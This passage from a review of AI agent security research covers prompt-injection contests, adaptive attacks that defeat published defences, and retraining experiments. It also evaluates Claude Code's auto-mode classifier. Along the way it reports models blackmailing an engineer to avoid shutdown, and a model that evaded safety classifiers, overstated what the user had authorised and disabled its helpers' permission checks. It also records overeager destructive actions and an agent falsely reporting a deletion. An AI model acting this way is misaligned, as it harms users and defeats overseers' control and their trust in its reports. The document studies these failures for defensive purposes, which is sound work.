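*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a contest that used only indirect attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen.

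To count as a success, a hijack generally had to be hidden as well as harmful. The researchers required this because most users read the final reply and not the long log of tool calls behind it. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary list of emails and misses the deadline. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply for any sign of what had happened. In seven scenarios the judges checked only the action, so a hijack could succeed there without being hidden.

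The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5, both smaller Anthropic models, and 4.8 per cent against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. These rates exclude four scenarios from a pilot round. Entrants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

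The concealment rule makes the models look harder to hijack than they were. The rate is a product:

share of attempts that count = share in which the agent does the harm × share of those in which it also hides it

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in about 53 per cent of those, which gives its headline rate of 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in about 24 per cent of the cases where it took it, so it must have acted harmfully in about 2 per cent of attempts, four times its headline rate. Even that figure may be too low, because entrants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging and had little reason to submit one in which the agent had disclosed the action.

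The lower figure is more relevant to a user's chance of being fooled, but the higher one is a better measure of alignment in the broad sense, because admitting to a hijack doesn't undo it. Neither figure shows that a model deceives people on its own initiative, since the attackers wanted the concealment and often asked for it outright. Ash's false report that it had deleted a secret is better evidence of that, because nobody had asked Ash to lie.

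Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off any filters normally used around their models, so the rates reflect the models more, and finished products less, than most security results do. By contrast, in Microsoft's contest *LLMail-Inject* (2025), 839 participants sent 208,095 attacks to a simulated email assistant with its defences on. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) lists the defences as classifiers that read the incoming text, classifiers that read the model's internal states, a second model acting as judge, a method of marking untrusted text, and all of these combined.

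The 2026 organisers also turned off extended reasoning on most of the models, to be fair to those that lack it. This may have made some of them easier to hijack. In later tests on Kimi K2, 30 per cent of a set of proven attacks succeeded with reasoning on and 35 per cent with it off. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the contest even though its reasoning was on.

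*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a blog post about the contest, warns that even a 0.5 per cent success rate is serious because a deployed agent may read thousands of outside documents a day. That is a little misleading, because the rate applies only to attacks and nearly all of those documents will be harmless. The attackers in the contest also knew more about their targets than most outsiders would, which is why the paper itself calls its rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But sending an email costs almost nothing, and at 0.5 per cent an attacker would need about 200 tries on average for each success, fewer than the number of invitations Block's team sent in a week.

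### Which attacks transfer

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53 per cent succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and 51 per cent against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, the two weakest targets. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5 per cent succeeded, or about 67 attacks, and a fair number of those were probably among the 44 in the set that had already succeeded against it during the contest.

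An attack's chance of working on another model depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44 to 81 per cent on the other models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Claude Opus 4.5 only 1 to 5 per cent of the time. No attack that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although 25 to 64 per cent of them worked on other vulnerable models. Results from the 2025 contest, which used an older set of models, followed the same pattern.

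Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits something more fundamental in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but the results fit about as well with a simpler explanation, that an attack strong enough to beat a well-defended model can also beat weaker ones, whether or not the models share a flaw. The researchers acknowledge that the transfer rates could also be inflated because entrants who beat one model could try the same attack on the next. Some of the attacks attributed to Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore have beaten weaker models first.

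The researchers also published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B that had failed on every closed model (one whose developer keeps its weights private). They chose these 95 because the attacks had failed elsewhere and so seemed safe to release. The selection therefore doesn't show that attacks on open models generally fail on closed ones. The full set contained 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B. If the 95 are all the ones that failed on every closed model, the other 181 worked on at least one.

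The most widely reported finding is a "universal" attack, a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. With only small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One entrant submitted all 63 versions. The next most general template worked in eight scenarios. The researchers identified these templates by grouping similar successful attacks, so the count of 21 scenarios doesn't measure how often the template failed. In the 2025 contest, a single template similarly broke 58 per cent of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B.

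These findings matter to a company that tests one model and deploys another. Suppose the firm with the email assistant red-teams it on Claude Opus 4.5, finds almost nothing, and then switches to a cheaper model. The test would not show that the new model is as resistant. The few attacks that worked would probably work on it about half the time or more, and many that the testers discarded as failures might succeed.

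Testing on a weak model and deploying a strong one is safer than the reverse, but the firm's report will list many vulnerabilities that the strong model doesn't have, and may miss all the rarer attacks that would work on it. In either case, the firm should keep its failed attacks along with the successful ones and rerun them all whenever the model changes. It should run each attack several times, because attacks that had succeeded often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

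Even an upgrade from the same vendor counts as a change. Of the proven attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That change was an improvement, but the firm could not have known that without testing.

In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, one of the researchers behind the 2025 contest said that attacks transfer 15 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and concluded that if an injection works in the wild, "it probably affects your agent deployment as well". "Probably" is too strong for a single attack, which has at most an even chance of transferring, but it seems about right for an attacker with a dozen of them.

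### Whether more capable models resist better

The contests offer limited support for the hope that hijacking will fade as models become more capable and better at spotting forged instructions. Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rate of attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. The more capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but with 13 models the result was not statistically significant.

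The paper calls the relationship weak, and Dziemian's blog post summarizes it as "Smarter ≠ safer". The data can't really establish that either, because with so few models, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7, a strong relationship, to about +0.3.

Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the science test, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. In the 2025 contest, GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to break. Within the Claude 4.5 family, however, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. If they are right, developers have to work at making models resist hijacking, and buyers can't infer that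 resistance from a model's scores on other tests.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, contributed to the analysis of this data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that the models differed sharply, in ways that did not consistently track capability, and that comparative tests can therefore help companies choose a model for an agent.

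### What the contests leave out

CAISI also values competitions because the attackers adapt to their target. But entrants are self-selected, and in the 2026 contest the top 50 accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, so its success rates largely reflect what those 50 people tried. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves, because most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160) and nobody knew which model was which.

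Prize rules also affect how many successful attacks a contest records. In 2025, Gray Swan awarded prizes partly for the total number of successes, which rewarded entrants for finding one attack that worked and reusing it across targets. The organisers of the 2026 contest removed only exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario, so an attack with one word changed still counted as new.

This weakens one of the more striking claims about that contest. Successes against every model continued at a roughly steady rate, and Dziemian concludes from the lack of a plateau that more effort always produced more breaks. It did, but those breaks did not necessarily reveal new weaknesses. Some of the curves steepened at about the time that entrants discovered a template they could reuse. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that large collections of software-generated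 attacks can have the same problem.

Other scoring rules discourage repetition. In *LLMail-Inject*, teams earned points for each level they solved, with bonuses for solving it early and for solving one that few other teams had. In a different Arena contest, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it worked in all of several test cases, and about 7 per cent of submissions passed.

The simulated tools may make agents look more vulnerable than they are. In the 2026 contest, attacks succeeded least often in the coding scenarios, which the organisers based on transcripts of real coding agents. The success rate was 2.5 per cent in these scenarios, against 4.8 per cent in the tool-calling ones. Dziemian and colleagues think the realism may explain the models' lower rate, since similar material could have appeared in their safety training. Alternatively, coding agents may simply be more cautious about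 running commands.

The single turn has the opposite effect, because an entrant planted one text and could not answer the agent's objections. Of the 27 strategies that the researchers identified, emotional manipulation had the lowest success rate, at 1.6 per cent. A strategy that fails in one planted message may work well when the attacker can keep talking, as the researcher who shamed Ash in Agents of Chaos could.

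Anthropic proposed the 2026 contest and its models did best in it, but the hidden names and automatic checks made favouritism in the scoring unlikely. Taking part may still help a developer later, because Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks on its own models so that it can train them to resist similar attacks.

### The autumn 2026 contest

Gray Swan's largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that it launched on 20 October, with new scenarios due each week until 2 November. No results appear to be public as of early December.

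Future results may be hard to compare with earlier ones. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. Turnout fits this explanation only loosely. A $40,000 contest drew 631 people in 2024, and another, with results published in 2026, drew 464. But a $171,800 contest between them drew nearly 2,000, so prize money probably matters too. If skilled attackers are becoming scarcer, attack success rates could fall even if the models stayed the same.

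Fredrikson also said that every model on the public Arena now has guardrails. A low success rate in the new contest could therefore be due to a filter, whereas the organisers of the contest published in March had asked for the filters to be off.

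## Controlled experiments on whether defences and fixes hold

Controlled experiments are better than competitions for testing whether a particular defence works, because the attackers, the scenarios and often the guardrails change from one competition to the next. In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the model and the tasks the same, change one thing, such as how hard the attacker tries or which examples the model trained on, and compare the results.

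They also need attacks that played no part in building the defence. A model that has trained on a thousand forged emails will probably resist those thousand, much as a pupil who has seen the exam paper will probably pass. What matters to a firm is how the model handles the next one. (Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, has used held-out attacks in a retest for the same reason.)

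### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used stronger attacks to retest twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had blocked almost every attack in their developers' own tests, but those tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks that took no account of the defence. The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used adaptive attacks with plenty of computing power, choosing for each defence the method they thought most likely to beat it.

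| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt, such as a reminder of the user's task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter that classifies text as safe or unsafe | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
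| A hidden check that relies on the attacker's ignorance of it | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents, MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent, but the new tests found 96 per cent. The rate against MELON was lower when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, but still 76 per cent.

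These percentages are not comparable with the competition rates, because an automated search can try many attacks on a task and needs only one to succeed.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest, and they broke every one they faced. The researchers compared the two approaches on a subset of scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. A defence could therefore survive a strong automated attack and still fail against a large group of people. Because the contestants' score was combined, it doesn't show that a typical contestant would beat the software.

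The three defences in the table's second row bear most directly on alignment, because only they change the model's own dispositions, while the others change its instructions or add something around it. The second-row results are not encouraging, because training on known attacks taught the models to resist those attacks without making them much more resistant in general. Some of the filter results also reflect badly on the model behind the filter, because an attack has to get past both. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Model Armor, Google's commercial filter, so the model itself must have failed to resist at least that often.

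These figures show whether an attacker could break each defence, but Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not consider how much effort that would take. When they attacked the filters, they also let the attacker see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely have. A defence that turns five minutes' work into a day's computing still protects a firm from most potential attackers, and Microsoft's red team hopes for little more than that. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop unsophisticated attacks, but they object to weak tests as evidence of robustness. No test can prove a defence robust, and a weak test can easily miss flaws that a stronger one would find.

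### Defences published since

Later defences have fared somewhat better, though few have faced an equally determined attacker.

Static tests still make defences look stronger than they are. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The best static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8 per cent.

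Some developers now test their own defences with adaptive attacks. *MINE* (2026) describes a defence that removes suspicious passages from a document. An attacker with full knowledge of the method succeeded about 5 per cent of the time on one set of documents and 23 per cent on another. The same people built the defence and designed the attack. Nasr and colleagues encourage this because the inventors are often best placed to find the weak points, but it does not replace testing by someone who wants to break the defence.

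The strongest current models also resist attacks for longer. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66 per cent at the largest budget tested. Most of the 2025 defences did much worse, although they were tested on different tasks. The drop suggests that more attacks would succeed with a larger budget. Results also depended on the attack used. An existing public attack broke only 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own broke 6 within 25 queries.

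Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement have done best so far. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine arrangements. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked each reply before it reached the user let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. However, a known secret is about the easiest thing to filter for, and a check on replies would not stop an agent from deleting a file.

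Other systems enforce fixed rules on what an agent may do, regardless of what the model decides. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that the evidence for these systems comes mostly from static tests, as it did for the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. They then tried an adaptive attack on one such system, Progent. With a small open model as the agent, Progent had cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. The adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. Narisetty and colleagues treat this result as a single data point because the test used one handwritten attack template against a weak model. Even if such rules hold up against stronger attackers, they protect the deployment without changing the model.

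### A larger collection of attacks and a weaker agent

Developers who want to change the model itself often attack it with an automated tool, collect the attacks that work and retrain the model on them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that a tool that finds more attacks will produce a more resistant model, by retraining the same model on different collections of attacks.

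The researchers, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and found 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in only 11.

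He and colleagues think the tools had got stuck repeating the same techniques. Each tool earns a reward whenever an attack succeeds, so once it finds a technique that works, it can keep earning rewards by rewording it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist a handful of techniques and remain vulnerable to others.

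To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model sort the attacks by technique. They then measured how well the techniques each tool had found so far accounted for a set of attacks that neither tool had produced. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stalled or declined after the first fifth of the run. These results support the explanation, but nobody has compared the language model's scoring with human judgements, and He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

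The gap between 19 and 11 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a difference of eight tasks in 40 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two results are treated as independent. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. PISmith's collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, though by only one or two tasks in two of them, and better by one task in the fourth. On Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those comparisons barely test the effect of having more attacks. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that more attacks always help, but very little reason to think that they do harm.

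The researchers' own remedy, a tool also called PIPETTE, supports the same conclusion. It gives the automated attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique it hasn't found before. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools, and produced the most resistant model. After the same reinforcement learning, attackers hijacked that model in 8 of the 40 tasks.

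PIPETTE also changes the retraining. The model learns to check whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. This is meant to avoid producing an agent that resists hijacking by giving up on its tasks. Llama-8B had done so after it was trained to copy examples built from PISmith's attacks: with no attacker present, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40 to 16 per cent. A test that counts only hijackings would record an improvement, even though an agent that abandons its user's work is hardly better aligned in the broad sense. With the full PIPETTE method, the same model completed 41 per cent.

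The full method also worked when attackers revised their attempts about 250 times per task. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, attackers succeeded in 37 of the 40 tasks before the retraining and 4 afterwards. The researchers had picked those 40 tasks because static attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so attack success rates would probably be lower on randomly selected tasks.

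The attacker was weak, however, which may make PIPETTE look more effective than it is. It was a small model working from general instructions that did not explain how PIPETTE works. Results for MetaSecAlign suggest how much this could matter. The adaptive attacks in He and colleagues' study beat it in at most 5 of 40 tasks (12.5 per cent), whereas Nasr and colleagues reached a 96 per cent success rate. The two studies did not use identical tasks and may not have used the same version of the model, but a stronger attacker might well undo much of PIPETTE's advantage too. He and colleagues also ran their tool only against the original model, so it could not find weaknesses that the retraining introduced.

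### Training on the test and training on reasons

A similar problem arises when nobody is attacking. In 2025, Anthropic placed models as agents in fictional dilemmas and found that some, including its own Claude 4 models, would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to remove this behaviour. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished their initial training on general text before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that text could not have included them.

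The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a dilemma much like those in the tests and did not misbehave. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then generated new answers in which the AI still behaved properly but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and nearly tripling the amount of training text reduced it to about 1 per cent.

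Training on cases like the test almost eliminated misbehaviour on the test itself, but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this kind of training was likely to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". The audited models appear to have included one trained on the largest set of examples with reasons. If so, giving reasons was not enough to reduce misbehaviour in the audits while the training situations stayed so close to the test.

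Training on a different set of examples generalised better. In these examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the AI gave a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The AI had no tools and faced no dilemma itself. Yet 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this material improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like material had. The resulting model also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

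The quality of the answers seems to have mattered a great deal, and merely talking about ethics in the training examples evidently did little. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent when they kept it.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

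Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the original behaviour. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They think that when the model worked as an agent, it fell back on patterns from its initial training text, which included science fiction about misbehaving AIs. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about the test's dilemmas. In one experiment, a large set of such stories, combined with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

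### Repairing a finding and repairing its cause

A model can fail by following an attacker's instructions or by misbehaving unprompted. A team that has just retrained a model to fix either failure does not yet know whether it changed the disposition behind the failure or only the result of the test.

Suppose the firm with the email assistant finds that the model disclosed confidential terms to close a deal. It trains the model on hundreds of negotiations in which an assistant keeps the terms secret, and the leaks stop. The model may have learned to respect confidentiality, or only to be careful in negotiations. More negotiation tests can't show which, because the results would be the same either way. The firm needs a test that shares the suspected cause of the leak but looks different, such as one where the model could fill a vacancy faster by sending a candidate other people's salaries.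 To design that test, the firm first needs some idea of why the model leaked the terms.

Examples of good behaviour do not by themselves determine what values a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents explaining how they should behave, then gave both identical training in aligned behaviour. The two models generalised to different values. A developer could not have predicted this from the later training examples alone.

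Repairs outside the model are easier to check than changes to the model itself. A programmer who fixes an SQL injection flaw can read the code and see why the attack no longer works. Nobody can yet read a model's weights with that confidence, although interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, are working towards it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts much of its effort into finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a less reliable guide to why they acted.

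Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training with current methods "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment is gloomier than the one Kutasov and colleagues at the same company gave in May 2026, but the two are compatible. The May experiments showed that some training generalizes further than other training, which can be true even if most training does not generalize very far.

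A method that works on one model may also do little for another. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour well beyond the training scenarios. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training material was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

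Raising a test score is becoming easier to automate. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, trained models against ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and privacy violations, and improved the target benchmarks for all ten. This could speed up real repairs, but it also means that a better score on the benchmark that guided the training is weak evidence that the cause of the failure is gone. Developers therefore need tests that neither the people nor the AI doing the repair has used.

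If a narrow repair stops a model from misbehaving in the test but not elsewhere, the developer loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains. Kutasov and colleagues still think it sensible to train directly against some narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. They judged that the blackmail was part of a much broader failure, and the audits supported this judgement, but they could not have confirmed it from the test score alone.

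## Developers' product tests and records of real use

A company that sells an agent can test the finished product, as outsiders can, but it can also look at what the agent did while customers used it. Anthropic has published both kinds of evidence about Claude Code, its programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Most of this evidence concerns one guardrail, auto mode, which Anthropic and two outside companies tested in several ways.

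Claude Code originally asked for the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. In auto mode, a classifier built on a second language model reviews the agent's riskier actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

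### What auto mode blocks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of protection. A probe scans the web pages, files and other material that Claude reads, and adds a warning if something looks like a prompt injection. A classifier then checks each action that could do serious damage before Claude carries it out. It receives the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

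Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager to help and go further than the user wanted, or it may misjudge what an action will affect. An attacker may have hijacked it, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. The classifier blocks the action whatever the reason, so a count of blocked actions includes several different problems, only some of which concern alignment.

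Anthropic uses "misalignment" only for a model's pursuit of its own goals, which it says it doesn't currently see in practice. On the broader usage, overeagerness is also a failure of alignment, because the agent crosses a limit its user intended. Anthropic describes three cases from its own staff's work. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

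The classifier stopped all three actions. Nobody was attacking, so these cases are better evidence about Claude's dispositions than most hijacking tests. They can't show how often Claude takes such actions, because Anthropic picked the examples and doesn't say how many sessions they came from.

In an early test, Anthropic ran the classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier let about nine (17 per cent) through. It missed only 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to a step that erases part of the work's history.

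Researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich built a benchmark around this weakness, with 128 scenarios that varied in how clear the user's authorisation was. Claude took 253 actions in them. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode gave some protection against high-risk operations but missed a large share of the unauthorised actions. Auto mode deliberately leaves some kinds of action unreviewed because the user can inspect them later, and these made up more than a third of the total. They can fairly be counted as misses by the product, but they aren't evidence of how well the classifier judges actions. The researchers also made many of the scenarios ambiguous on purpose, so the miss rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

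### Human reviewers compared with the classifier

For its main comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a special test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

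Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

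The testers had much less to lose than a developer working on her own laptop, so real users may catch more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. But even at four times that rate, they would catch only about 54 per cent. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that the classifier catches more than a typical reviewer, at least when commands are as obviously dangerous as these.

The published comparison leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. In Anthropic's earlier test, though, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. Anthropic also reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and offers this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". That may be true, but false alarms could also explain the figure. At a rate of 0.4 per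 cent, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10 per cent chance of at least one block even if Claude never attempted anything dangerous.

The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have allowed 11 per cent of the dangerous actions. Adding a human reviewer would barely have helped, because the classifier and the testers together caught 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. In practice, people might pay even less attention if they knew a classifier was also checking.

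The study compares two guardrails, a person and a classifier, in situations where something dangerous is about to happen. Because the organisers chose the commands, it provides no evidence about Claude's alignment. Records of real use are more informative about how often Claude would create such a situation.

### Flagged sessions from real work

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode.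 Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every level of severity it tested.

This design's great advantage over the others is that Claude was doing real work and took the harmful actions itself. Its weakness is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the monitoring may not have flagged the two modes equally often. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and Claude did serious unrequested harm in 63 of them. If the monitoring flagged those 63 and 937 harmless sessions under manual approval, the share there would be 6.3 per cent. If it flagged the 63 harmful sessions and 2,562 harmless ones in auto mode, the share there would be 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so readers can't check for this bias. It could equally run the other way and hide part of auto mode's benefit.

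Users had also chosen their mode, because auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions would have included more of the work where a severe accident was possible. The change of default in August offers a better comparison, because it moved many users into auto mode at once, whatever they were working on. Anthropic could compare harm per session across all sessions just before and just after the change.

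Monitoring real use can also show how a model behaves towards its guardrails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, describes what the company found when it monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that exaggerates its authority to finish a job is not keeping to its limits. Such exaggeration also supports Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's explanations from the classifier.

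These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. A completion is a single model output, and a long task may need hundreds. If the true rate were 0.01 per cent and the cases were independent, a task with 300 completions would have about a 3 per cent chance of including at least one. The count includes only cases that the monitoring caught.

OpenAI now tests for this sort of behaviour before release. Its October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes evaluations of whether the models obey restrictions and respect Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode.

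### Apollo Research's retest

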